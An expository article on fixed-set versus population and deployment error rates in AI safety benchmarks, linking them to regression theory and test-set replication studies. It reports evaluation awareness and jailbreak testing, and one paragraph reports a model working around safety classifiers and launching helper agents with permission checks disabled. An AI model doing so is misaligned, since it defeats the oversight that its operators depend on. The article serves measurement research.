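# Fixed-design and random-design error in AI safety benchmarks: whether scores on a fixed item set estimate deployment risk

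## What a score on a fixed item set estimates

Fixed-design error is a predictor's average error on new outcomes at a fixed list of inputs, while random-design error is its average error at new inputs from the same source. The distinction matters for AI safety benchmarks, which are fixed lists of prompts that developers use to measure how often a language model gives harmful answers. Regulators and customers usually want to know how often the model gives harmful answers to prompts from the public that are not on the list.

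Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, contains a typical safety score. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counted the share of responses that did not help with the harm. Through the API, the interface by which programmers reach the model directly, that share was 94.67% (± 0.73%). On claude.ai, the consumer chat product, it was 99.53% (± 0.08%). The corresponding failure rates are 5.33% and 0.47%. (The model already has a successor, which the company presented on 9 November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

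Three facts suggest that fewer than 5.33% of API prompts in actual use will draw a harmful answer. Every test prompt asks for something harmful, while most real prompts do not. Anthropic also graded conservatively and switched off the extra safeguards that surround the model in production. Other differences could push the rate up, for instance if users find ways of asking that the test prompts lack. Inferring more from the score requires defining exactly which rate the test estimates and which rate the reader wants.

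### Items, runs and failure probabilities

An item is one test prompt or task, plus whatever a grader needs to judge the answer. The item set is a benchmark's fixed list of items. A scorer turns each response into a verdict and consists of a judge (often another language model), a rubric and a threshold. The score is the share of responses that receive a given verdict. Anthropic uses the share of harmless responses, but in the arithmetic below the score is the share of failures, so lower is better.

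An item includes the exact wording and layout of its prompt, so two laboratories that use the same questions in different layouts have different item sets. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested several models on ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark, in two common prompt styles. Changing the style raised Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy from 56.7% to 81.3% and lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%. Those models are old and the test measured ability, so the figures are only of historical interest.

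An item is also easy to confuse with a run. One Anthropic test of influence operations has 16 scenarios, and a second model plays the user in ten separate conversations per scenario, for a total of 160 conversations. If the scenario is the item, the test has 16 items with ten runs each, and running more conversations per scenario would not increase the number of situations it covers.

Runs of the same item can differ because software picks a language model's words partly at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Suppose that after some harmful request the model gives 98% to tokens that open a refusal and 2% to tokens that open a compliant answer. About one run in fifty will then start to comply, and it will often continue to do so because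 each later token depends on the earlier ones. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the software makes hundreds or thousands of these draws before the answer begins.

A pass or fail on one run is a single random draw, so the stable property of an item is its failure probability. This probability, written f(x) for item x, is the chance that the scorer judges one sampled response to x a failure. It depends on the model, its settings and the scorer as well as on x. Even a small f(x) matters when an attacker can try many times. If f(x) = 0.001 and attempts are independent, someone who sends the same prompt 700 times has about an even chance of at least one failure. This is one reason why OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a test in which the model succeeds only if it withstands all n attacks.

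### Three rates

The fixed-set rate, F, is the average failure probability over the items actually in the benchmark:

F = [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)] / n

This is the fixed-design quantity, for which the inputs stay the same and only the responses are new. A score estimates F, and running each item more times can bring the estimate as close to F as the developer wants.

The item-population rate, Q, is the average failure probability over all items that the benchmark's recipe could have produced. The recipe is the whole procedure for producing the items, including who wrote the prompts, what instructions they were given, and which prompts they threw out. Q is the random-design quantity when new items come from the same recipe. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes the same distinction between performance on the fixed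 item set and performance over the item population, using the terms benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

How far F can differ from Q depends on how failures are distributed across items. Suppose two benchmarks both have F = 5%. In the first, the model fails each item with probability 0.05. In the second, it always fails one item in twenty and never fails the rest. If all items that could be drawn for the first benchmark behave like those on its list, a new list will also give 5%. A new list for the second could give 3% or 8%, depending on how many of the always-failed items it includes.

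Q can be hard to define because few benchmarks are random samples. People write items, borrow them from older sets, or keep the ones that a model got wrong. In that last case, the selection procedure includes a filter, and Q describes the prompts that pass it.

The deployment rate, D, is the rate of harm per prompt in real use. One can also define it per conversation, provided the other rates use the same unit. D is specific to a product and period, because the mix of users and requests can change from month to month.

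### The identity and its four gaps

Two intermediate rates, M and G, lie between Q and D, making a sequence of five. M is the mean of f over the prompts that users send, which is the failure rate a developer would get by putting those prompts through the test. G is the rate at which the same scorer would find failures in the responses that users actually receive.

| Rate | Prompts | Circumstances | What counts |
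|---|---|---|---|
| F, fixed-set rate | items in the benchmark | test | scorer's verdict |
| Q, item-population rate | all items the recipe could produce | test | scorer's verdict |
| M, mean of f over deployment prompts | prompts users send | test | scorer's verdict |
| G, scored failure rate in use | prompts users send | real use | scorer's verdict |
| D, deployment rate | prompts users send | real use | harm that matters |

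Each row differs from the one above it in a single column. The difference between D and F is therefore a sum of four steps:

D − F = (Q − F) + (M − Q) + (G − M) + (D − G)

The terms on the right are, in order, the item-sampling gap, the prompt-mix gap, the behaviour-change gap and the measurement gap. Q, M and G each occur once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave D − F. This holds for any numbers, so the identity predicts nothing. It is useful for sorting evidence, because an experiment that varies one column and holds the others fixed can measure one gap.

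The item-sampling gap, Q − F, arises by chance because the benchmark contains only some of the items that its recipe could have produced. It tends to shrink as the number of items grows. Classical random-design error covers only this gap. The theory gives an exact formula in least-squares regression, but it assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. Deployment inputs may not, and for a safety benchmark it would be surprising if they did.

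The prompt-mix gap, M − Q, arises because users send different kinds of prompts from those in the benchmark, and in different proportions. Statisticians call this general problem covariate shift. Adding more items produced the same way does not reduce the gap. Collecting items from real traffic does not help much either if the collector keeps only the difficult ones. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from conversations that resemble real ones, but it picks cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, so it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

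The behaviour-change gap, G − M, arises because the model may answer the same prompt differently in use than under test. One possible cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. The size of this effect is often unknown. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a sibling of Fable 5.2, leaves it unclear how often the model recognises tests and offers little or no estimate of how much this changes its behaviour. A simpler cause is the software around the model. Claude.ai adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message, and in Anthropic's test the failure rate with those instructions was less than a tenth of the rate without them. If the API figure were used to forecast the failure rate on claude.ai, the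 gap would include that whole difference.

The last gap is the measurement gap, D − G, between what the scorer counts as a failure and the harm that matters. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked for an injection dose, and the model declined to name it but explained how to make an injection safer. The scorer flagged many responses of this kind for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Anthropic says the grading is "deliberately conservative" so that its staff see more kinds of possible failure. The scored rate overstates the harm if some flagged responses are harmless, and understates it if the scorer misses subtle failures.

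The order of the steps matters a little. This ladder measures the behaviour-change gap on users' prompts. Comparing test and real use on the benchmark's own items first, and changing the prompts afterwards, would give the same total but might divide it differently. For example, if a model behaved less carefully in real use only during long coding sessions of a kind the benchmark lacks, a comparison on benchmark items would find no change in behaviour.

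### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose a recipe produces two kinds of item. Of all the items it could produce, 95% fail with probability 0.001 and 5% fail with probability 0.2. Then

Q = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01095, or 1.095%.

A developer draws 200 items by this recipe and runs each one 50 times, for a total of 10,000 responses. The score's precision depends on what the developer wants it to estimate.

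For these 200 items, chance error comes only from the randomness of the responses. A single verdict on an item has variance f(1 − f), which is about 0.001 for an easy item and 0.16 for a hard one. If the list contains the expected 190 easy and 10 hard items, the average variance is 0.00895. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.09 percentage points.

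For new items from the same source, the standard error is about 0.32 points, more than three times as large, because the number of hard items on the list also varies by chance. That number averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 3, and each extra hard item adds 0.1 points to F. For the same model, two lists from the same source can have F = 0.80% with 7 hard items and F = 1.39% with 13.

More runs hardly help with this. If the developer runs each item 1,000 times instead of 50, the standard error for these items falls to 0.02 points, but for new items it only falls from 0.32 to 0.31. Using the original 10,000 responses on 10,000 different items, with one run each, would reduce the standard error for Q to 0.10, but someone would have to write and check those items. A ± beside a published score can refer to either kind of error, and a reader who mistakes one for the other may misjudge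 the error by a factor of three or more.

Now let the model loose on the public, and suppose for the moment that it behaves as it did under test and that the scorer's verdicts are right. If the hard kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of real traffic, the failure rate is

0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0012, or 0.12%.

If the hard kind makes up 20%, the rate is

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0408, or 4.1%.

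Per million prompts, that is about 1,200 failures in one case and 41,000 in the other, with the same model and the same f for each kind of prompt. A developer whose score was exactly 1.095%, and who allowed two standard errors for new items on either side, would report a range from about 0.45% to 1.74%. Both deployment rates lie well outside it. The interval is correct for the item-sampling gap, but the rate changed because the prompt mix changed.

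The same example illustrates the whole identity, with made-up values for the two remaining gaps. Suppose the list contains 13 hard items, so that F is 1.394%, and hard prompts make up 0.1% of traffic. Suppose also that the model fails 1.5 times as often in use as under test, that half of the responses the scorer flags are harmless, and that the scorer misses no harmful responses. Then Q = 1.095%, M = 0.120%, G = 0.180% and D = 0.090%. The four successive gaps are −0.299, −0.975, +0.060 and −0.090 percentage points, which add up to D − F = −1.304.

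In this example the model behaves markedly worse in use than under test, yet the benchmark overstates the risk about fifteenfold. The fixed-set rate is an upper bound on the risk for this traffic, but someone who compared only the first and last figures might assume that it is a safe bound in general. With 20% hard prompts and everything else unchanged, D would be about 3.1%, more than twice the fixed-set rate.

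### Ranking models, detecting failures and estimating rates

Some uses of a score do not require D. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, starts with practices for defining an evaluation's objective and then choosing benchmarks. NIST adds that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. For safety scores, it helps to distinguish three objectives: ranking models, detecting that a failure exists, and estimating how often it happens.

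Ranking models depends less on accurate absolute failure rates than other uses of a score do. If models A and B take the same test, the difference between their deployment rates equals the difference between their fixed-set rates plus the difference between their total gaps. Any part the gaps share cancels. A scorer that adds one point to every model's failure rate doesn't change the order, and an unlucky draw of hard items will usually raise both models' failure rates. OpenAI treats its own benchmark figures for earlier models as comparative, offering them "to shed light on relative performance".

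Changing the configuration can reverse the ranking of two models. In Anthropic's single-request test through the API, Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless response rate of the five Claude models compared, 94.67% against 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. On claude.ai, the order reversed, with 99.53% for Fable 5.1 and 98.54% for Opus 5. The system prompt raised Fable 5.1's rate more than Opus 5's. A customer choosing between them needs the ranking for the configuration they will use.

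The choice of items can also bias a ranking. OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, on a fixed set written by attacker models that were instructed to break past GPT models. The older models refuse less often on this set than GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI notes one should expect. Prompts written to defeat the older models will make them look worse than a neutral set would. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training data, which is a fair check on whether Astra merely learned to resist familiar attacks but does not remove the bias against the older models. The comparison is good evidence that old attacks have stopped working, but weaker evidence about how much safer Astra is against attacks aimed at it.

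One failure is enough for detection. If a response is truly harmful and came from the model as people will use it, then f(x) is above zero for that prompt, however odd or rare the prompt is. Deliberately difficult items suit this purpose because they make failures more likely to appear, which also makes them poor for estimating rates. A clean result is much less informative. An item that fails 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing 50 runs in a row, and items outside the set are never run. OpenAI added a similar caution to its alignment results in a revision of 9 September, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

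Estimation is the only use that requires, for each of the four gaps in the identity, either a measurement or an argument that the gap is small. Someone who wants to know how many harmful answers a million users will receive, or whether a rate falls below a legal or internal limit, needs D itself, and an error in any gap becomes an error in the answer. A benchmark can be excellent for ranking and detection and still leave D uncertain by a factor of ten.

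Developers can avoid this problem by measuring how often a model misbehaves in actual use. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1, and reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Because these completions came from real work, estimating the rate for that workforce doesn't require generalising from an item set or correcting the mix of prompts. The measurement gap remains, because the count includes only the incidents the monitor detected. The figure also describes only Anthropic's own staff, whose requests are unlikely to resemble the public's.

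## Least-squares regression, where the gap between the two errors can be calculated

The distinction between fixed-design and random-design error comes from regression, and for least squares the difference between them has an exact formula in some cases. The data are n pairs (x, y), where each x is a list of p numbers, such as the floor area and age of a house, and y is an outcome, such as its price. Outcomes follow y = μ(x) + ε, where μ(x) is the true average outcome at x and ε is random noise with variance σ². Least squares fits a linear formula for predicting y from x, using the p coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on the n pairs. The prediction at xᵢ is called the fitted value, ŷᵢ.

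Someone who then asks how accurate the formula is may mean any of three things:

- Training error is the average of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² over the same n pairs that determined the coefficients.
- In-sample error is the expected average of (yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)², where yᵢ* is a fresh outcome at the same xᵢ. This is fixed-design error.
- Out-of-sample error is the expected value of (y₀ − ŷ₀)² for a new pair (x₀, y₀) from the same source. This is random-design error.

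*Submodel Selection and Evaluation in Regression. The X-Random Case* (Breiman and Spector, 1992) illustrates the difference with a classroom example. A teacher gives a first-year class a 40-question questionnaire and works out a formula that predicts the answer to one question from the other 39. Next year's students will differ in all 40 answers, so out-of-sample error describes how well the formula will do for them. In-sample error would be the right measure only if the new students gave the same 39 answers as the old ones and differed just in the answer being predicted.

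### Optimism and Mallows' Cp

Training error is usually too low, because the analyst chooses the coefficients and checks them on the same data. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, calls the shortfall optimism. In the regression problem above, it is in-sample error minus training error. One of Efron's examples uses distance to predict whether a professional football player will make a field goal. A rule with two coefficients got 31 of 100 kicks wrong, and Efron estimated that this error rate was 1.2 percentage points too low. The same kind of rule, fitted to a random 20 of those kicks, got 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points.

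For squared error, the formula for optimism takes a few lines of algebra. At one training point, the expected difference between the error on a fresh outcome and the error on the old one is

E(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² − E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)².

Expand both squares. The old and fresh outcomes have the same distribution, so the terms in yᵢ*² and yᵢ² cancel, and so do the two terms in ŷᵢ². That leaves 2E(yᵢŷᵢ) − 2E(yᵢ*ŷᵢ). The fresh outcome is independent of the fitted value, so E(yᵢ*ŷᵢ) is just E(yᵢ)E(ŷᵢ), and the remainder is twice the covariance of yᵢ and ŷᵢ. Averaging over the n points gives

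optimism = (2/n) × [Cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + Cov(yₙ, ŷₙ)].

Each covariance measures how strongly an outcome affects the prediction at its own point. Optimism is therefore zero for a rule that ignores the data and large for one that fits every outcome closely. The formula holds for any fitting method.

In least squares, every fitted value is a weighted sum of all n outcomes. If hᵢᵢ is the weight of yᵢ in its own fitted value, then Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = σ²hᵢᵢ, and the n weights always add up to p. (In the simplest case, p = 1 and the prediction is the plain average of the outcomes. Each outcome then has weight 1/n, and the weights add up to 1.) Optimism is therefore 2σ²p/n. Adding it to the training error gives the statistic Cp, which Colin Mallows published in 1973:

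Cp = training error + 2σ²p/n.

Cp is an unbiased estimate of in-sample error if the analyst knows σ² and did not use the same data to choose the variables. It stays unbiased even if the true relation is not linear, because the training error already includes any misfit at the points xᵢ.

### From the same inputs to new ones

Cp corrects for reusing the outcomes but not for predicting at new inputs. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) distinguishes three settings. In Fixed-X, the training inputs are not random, and the analyst predicts at those same inputs. In Same-X, the training inputs are drawn at random, but the analyst still predicts only at them. In Random-X, the analyst predicts at newly drawn inputs. For least squares, optimism is 2σ²p/n in both Fixed-X and Same-X, so making the training inputs random does not change it, but predicting at new inputs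 does.

Write ErrS for the Same-X error and ErrR for the Random-X error. The Same-X error has three parts:

ErrS = σ² + B + V.

B is the squared bias, which arises when no linear formula can match μ(x). V is the variance of the predictions, which arises because different random outcomes would have led to different coefficients. At new inputs, both can change, and Rosset and Tibshirani call the changes excess bias (B⁺) and excess variance (V⁺):

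ErrR = ErrS + B⁺ + V⁺.

They prove that neither excess term can be negative for least squares. The proof for bias compares two fits. Suppose there is no noise, and an analyst fits one linear formula to an old set of n inputs and another to a new set of the same size from the same source. The new formula is the closest linear fit to the new set, so the old formula's error there is at least as large. Because both sets come from the same source, the new formula's error on the new set equals, on average, the old formula's error on the old set. The old formula's average error on new inputs is therefore at least as large as its average error on the inputs it was fitted to.

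The argument for variance is easiest to follow with a single coefficient b, so that the prediction at x is bx. If S is the sum of the squared training inputs, the variance of b is σ²/S and the variance of the prediction at x is σ²x²/S. The average of this prediction variance over the training inputs is exactly σ²/n, whatever S is. At a new input, the average is σ² × E(x²) × E(1/S), and the average of 1/S is never less than 1 divided by the average of S. (If S is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average of 1/S is 2/3, while 1 divided by the average of S is 1/2.) Since the average of S is nE(x²), the variance at new inputs is at least σ²/n. With p coefficients, the argument uses a matrix version of the same inequality.

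If the inputs follow a normal distribution and n is greater than p + 1, the excess variance has an exact value:

V⁺ = (σ²p/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1).

It does not depend on how the p inputs correlate with one another, or on whether the true relation is linear.

### The gap in numbers

In an example with n = 100, p = 50, σ² = 1 and normal inputs, the true relation is linear, so B and B⁺ are zero. The expected training error is σ²(n − p)/n = 0.5, because the 50 coefficients fit half of the noise. Adding the optimism of 2 × 50/100 = 1 gives an in-sample error of 1.5. Adding the excess variance of 0.5 × 51/49 = 0.52 gives an out-of-sample error of 2.02. Predicting with the true coefficients would give an error of 1, the variance of the noise.

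The same calculation with other sample sizes, still with 50 coefficients, gives these values:

| Sample size n | Training error | In-sample error | Out-of-sample error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.167 | 1.833 | 6.556 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 2.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.950 | 1.050 | 1.053 |

With 1,000 pairs, the in-sample and out-of-sample errors are almost equal. With 60, the out-of-sample error is more than three times the in-sample error, and the training error is lowest even though the formula predicts worst.

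Rosset and Tibshirani add V⁺ to Cp and call the result RCp:

RCp = training error + (σ²p/n) × [2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)].

With n = 100, this averages 0.5 + 0.5 × (2 + 51/49) = 2.02, as it should. An analyst who does not know σ² can estimate it from the fit, which turns RCp into Sp, a criterion John Tukey described in 1967. A correction for new inputs is therefore older than Cp. At p/n = 0.5, however, estimating σ² makes the variance of the estimated prediction error roughly 16 times as large.

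The shape of the input distribution can matter as much as the sample size. Breiman and Spector ran simulations with 40 variables, 60 cases and σ² = 1. They measured model error, which is the prediction error summed over all cases, excluding the noise that no formula can predict. The full 40-variable model had a model error of about 40 with fixed inputs, about 120 with new inputs from a normal distribution, and above 300 with new inputs from a lognormal distribution, which is skewed and produces occasional extreme values. At 160 cases, the lognormal figure was still almost 100. A few extreme inputs can largely determine some coefficients, and an equally extreme new input then magnifies any error in those coefficients.

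### When the true relation is not linear

The worked example has no bias because it assumes the true function is linear. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated both a linear and a nonlinear true function, with n = 100 and p = 50. The linear function was the sum of the 50 inputs, and the nonlinear one was proportional to the sum of their absolute values. They combined each function with three input distributions: normal, uniform, and a t distribution, whose long tails produce more extreme values.

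When the true function was nonlinear, the excess bias was larger than the in-sample bias, so moving to new inputs more than doubled the total squared bias. With 50 coefficients and only 100 training points, a linear model can fit a nonlinear function more closely at those points, but the same coefficients can take it further from the function elsewhere. The training error includes the misfit at the training points but not the extra misfit at new inputs.

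For this reason, RCp did well when the truth was linear and badly when it was nonlinear. In the nonlinear cases, its mean squared error as an estimate of out-of-sample error was up to ten times that of leave-one-out cross-validation. Cross-validation fits the formula n times, each time leaving out one pair and testing the fit on that pair. It makes no assumption about the shape of μ(x), because it tests each fit on a point the fit did not use. The formula for V⁺ agreed well with the simulations for normal and uniform inputs, but for the long-tailed inputs the simulated value was considerably higher.

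### Methods for which new inputs are easier

Least squares always does at least as well on its own inputs as on new ones, but some other methods do not. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty of strength λ on large coefficients. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that its excess bias is never negative, but that its excess variance turns negative once λ is large enough. In a simulation with 300 training points, 100 inputs and outcomes that were pure noise, the excess variance was negative for λ above about 250. As λ grows in this example, the variance at new inputs approaches 75% of the variance at the training inputs. Because the example had no bias, the out-of-sample error was also the smaller of the two errors above that threshold.

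This happens because a heavily penalised prediction is close to a weighted sum of all the training outcomes, with more weight on those from similar inputs. No input is more similar to a training point than the point itself, so its own noisy outcome gets an especially large weight in its prediction. A new point has no outcome in the data, so its prediction doesn't include such noise. But the absolute effect is small, because both variances approach zero as λ grows.

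The difference is much larger for interpolators, models that reproduce every training outcome exactly, as large neural networks often come close to doing. An interpolator predicts yᵢ at xᵢ, so its error on a fresh outcome is yᵢ* − yᵢ, the difference between two independent draws of noise. Every interpolator therefore has an in-sample error of 2σ², but their errors at new inputs vary widely. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the out-of-sample error of a well-behaved interpolator falls towards σ², the lowest error any predictor can achieve, as n grows.

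Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, uses the same fact to explain why double descent seemed to contradict textbook theory. In double descent, a model's error rises as it gains parameters, peaks near the point where it can just fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. Curth observes that much of the theory was about in-sample error, which stays at 2σ² for every interpolator, so the second fall can appear only in error at new inputs.

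Other recent work extends the distinction beyond ordinary regression. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (Luo and Zhu, 2025) computes optimism at new inputs for kernel methods and small neural networks, and uses it to measure a model's complexity. *Fixed and Random Covariance Regression Analyses* (Zou, Lan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict how several outcomes vary together, such as the returns on different stocks. It finds that new inputs can again raise both bias and variance, and that treating random inputs as fixed can give misleading error estimates.

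### Which results carry over to benchmarks

For a safety benchmark, a prompt replaces x, a language model replaces the fitted formula, and the failure probability f(x) replaces squared error. The fixed-set rate F then corresponds to in-sample error, and the item-population rate Q to out-of-sample error. However, the analogy fails in how the inputs affect the model. In the worked example, in-sample error was lower than out-of-sample error because the same 100 inputs had determined the coefficients. A benchmark's items have had no such influence if the model's developer neither trained it on them nor used them to make decisions about it.

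Such a benchmark has no optimism. If its items are a random draw from everything the recipe could produce, the expected value of f(xᵢ) is Q for every item. The expected value of F is therefore also Q, and the item-sampling gap, Q − F, averages zero over all the lists the recipe could produce. F for a particular list can still be above or below Q (with a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points in the earlier example with 200 items), but adding a penalty like the one in Cp or RCp would make the estimate worse.

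Training on the items can bias the gap in one direction, so that the score understates the failure rate on new items. Suppose the list in that example has the expected 190 easy and 10 hard items, so that F and Q are both 1.095%. The developer then trains the model until it fails the 10 hard items no more often than the easy ones, and F drops to 0.1%. If the training doesn't help with hard prompts outside the list, Q stays at 1.095% and the gap is about one percentage point, more than three times its standard deviation. If the training also fixes half of all other hard prompts, Q falls to about 0.6% and the gap is about half a percentage point.

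The gap is unlikely to go the other way here, although it can in ridge regression and interpolation. An interpolator does worse on its training inputs than on new ones because it copies the noise in its training outcomes. A developer who trains on a harmful prompt will normally supply a sound refusal as the target, which leaves little noise to copy. A closer parallel is Curth's example of a rule that predicts the outcome of the nearest training point. Without noise, this rule has no in-sample error, but it still makes mistakes at new inputs because the nearest training point is not an exact match.

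Developers can also create a gap without training on any of the benchmark's items, by using the benchmark to choose between versions of a model. If ten versions had the same Q, and their scores had independent chance errors of 0.32 points, the lowest score would be about half a point too low on average. In practice, the effect would be smaller, because all ten versions are tested on the same items and so share much of that error.

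Breiman and Spector measured this effect. They produced a sequence of 41 models with 0 to 40 variables, chose the one that did best on an independent test set, and compared its estimated model error with the true value. In one setting with 60 cases and normal inputs, the estimate averaged 28.7 and the true value averaged 35.1. The estimate was therefore about 18% too low, even though the test set was not used to fit the coefficients. Adding the unavoidable noise back to both figures reduces the shortfall to about 7% of total prediction error.

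The estimates were far worse when the variables were chosen with the training data. In the same setting, a shortcut form of cross-validation that did not repeat this choice each time it left out a case gave an average estimate of −7.6 for a true model error of 83.0. Breiman and Spector found that Cp behaved similarly. *The Little Bootstrap and other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression* (1992) also reports highly biased results for Cp with fixed inputs. The penalty 2σ²p/n accounts for the number of coefficients in the final formula but not for the search that led to it. A developer who tries many training recipes and keeps the one with the best safety score is running the same kind of search.

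We can't correct a benchmark score with a version of RCp, because none of the quantities it would need are available. A language model has far more parameters than any benchmark has items, so p no longer measures how closely the model can fit the items. Patil and colleagues define an effective number of parameters for such models, but calculating it requires an estimate of the error at new inputs, which is what the correction is meant to supply. Luo and Zhu can estimate optimism for almost any predictor by simulation, but their method requires refitting the predictor many times on fresh outcomes, which is easy for a regression but prohibitively expensive for a frontier language model.

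The size of the gap in regression is also a poor guide to its size in safety benchmarks. Rosset and Tibshirani argue from general theory that the difference between ErrR and ErrS should usually be small compared with either error, partly because both errors include σ², the noise that no predictor can remove. A failure rate has no such floor, so a well-trained model can have an F close to zero, and then even a small absolute gap may be many times the score.

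Curth notes that overfitting remains a concern when training inputs are likely to come up again, since in-sample error is then the relevant measure. Some deployment traffic does repeat training inputs, because people copy published jailbreak prompts word for word. For those prompts, a low failure rate on the trained items is a real gain in safety. For other items, a developer who has trained on a benchmark or used it to select models needs new items made by the same recipe. Comparing scores on the old and new items then shows how large the gap has become. Researchers have made this comparison for ImageNet and school mathematics.

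## Test sets redrawn by the same recipe: ImageNet and school mathematics

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described an item-sampling problem, the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, in which an experimenter tests people on a few words and then draws conclusions about words in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells Clark's thought experiment, which he took from Coleman (1964). One experimenter believes that people do some task, such as typing, better with nouns than with verbs, and another believes the opposite. Both are wrong, because there is no difference over the whole language. Yet each picks some nouns and verbs at random, recruits participants, and finds a statistically significant difference in the direction they expected.

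A made-up example shows how easily this happens. Suppose nouns and verbs take equally long to type on average, but individual words vary around that average with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. If an experimenter picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs, the true averages of the two lists will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32 milliseconds. With enough participants to bring the standard error for these particular words down to 5 milliseconds, any difference above 10 milliseconds will look significant. About three experiments in four will find such a difference, half with nouns faster and half with verbs faster. Recruiting more people makes false findings more common, because the experiment then measures the accidental difference between the lists more precisely.

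The experimenters treated the words as a fixed effect, as if the particular choice of words made no difference to the conclusion, when they should have treated them as a random effect. A benchmark user who takes the fixed-set rate F for the item-population rate Q makes the same mistake. Here the benchmark items correspond to the words, and repeated runs correspond to the participants. One way to find out how much the mistake matters is to draw a second set of items and compare the results.

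### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 rebuilt

In the best-known attempt to redraw test sets by the same recipe, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. The image classifiers they tested are now only of historical interest, but few later experiments have been as thorough.

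For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 new pictures from the same source as the original and matched the keywords within each class. Two graduate students did the labelling, which paid workers had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team collected photographs uploaded to Flickr, an image-hosting site, at roughly the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then viewed the pictures in grids of 48 and selected those that showed a given class. The final set had 10,000 pictures.

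Every model did worse on the new sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Yet the ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, the model in first place fell to third and the one in fourth rose to first, but many others kept their exact positions. Error rates, which are closer to what a safety benchmark measures, show how little a stable ranking guarantees about the rates themselves:

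| Model | Error on original set | Error on new set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| Older method on CIFAR-10 (random features) | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 |
| Best on ImageNet | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 |
| Older method on ImageNet (Fisher vectors) | 64.9% | 75.9% | 1.2 |

The best CIFAR-10 model lost the fewest points, but its error rate nearly tripled. The original benchmark was reliable for choosing a model, but not for forecasting how many mistakes it would make.

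Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts. If F and Q belong to the original set, and F′ and Q′ to the new set and its recipe, then

F − F′ = (F − Q) + (Q − Q′) + (Q′ − F′).

F − Q is the item-sampling gap with its sign reversed. Recht and colleagues call it the adaptivity gap, because years of tuning models on the same test pictures could have made F too low. Q − Q′ is the distribution gap, which arises if the new recipe differs slightly from the old one. Q′ − F′ is the new set's chance error, which for 10,000 pictures is at most about one point with 95% confidence.

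The drops were therefore too large to be due to chance. Tuning also looked like an unlikely cause. If researchers had been fitting the test pictures rather than getting better at the task, later models should have gained less on the new set than on the old. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this argument can't rule out a loss from tuning that was the same for all models.

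The remaining explanation was the recipe for building the test set. The team made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of Flickr pictures, changing only how they used the workers' choices. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it for its class. When the team matched the selection frequencies of the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. When they required a frequency of at least 0.7, it was 3.2 points lower, and when they took the most frequently selected pictures, it was 2.1 points higher. All three sets had correct labels, but average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the lowest and highest. That is roughly the full range of accuracy among the convolutional networks that followed AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep-learning boom.

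### A selection bias in the new ImageNet set

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the version with matched frequencies, which should have been the fairest copy, was harder than it looked because the matching relied on noisy measurements. The paper illustrates the problem with two piles of coins. One contains only rigged coins that always land heads, and the other only fair coins. Someone who wants to match the piles flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time in future flips.

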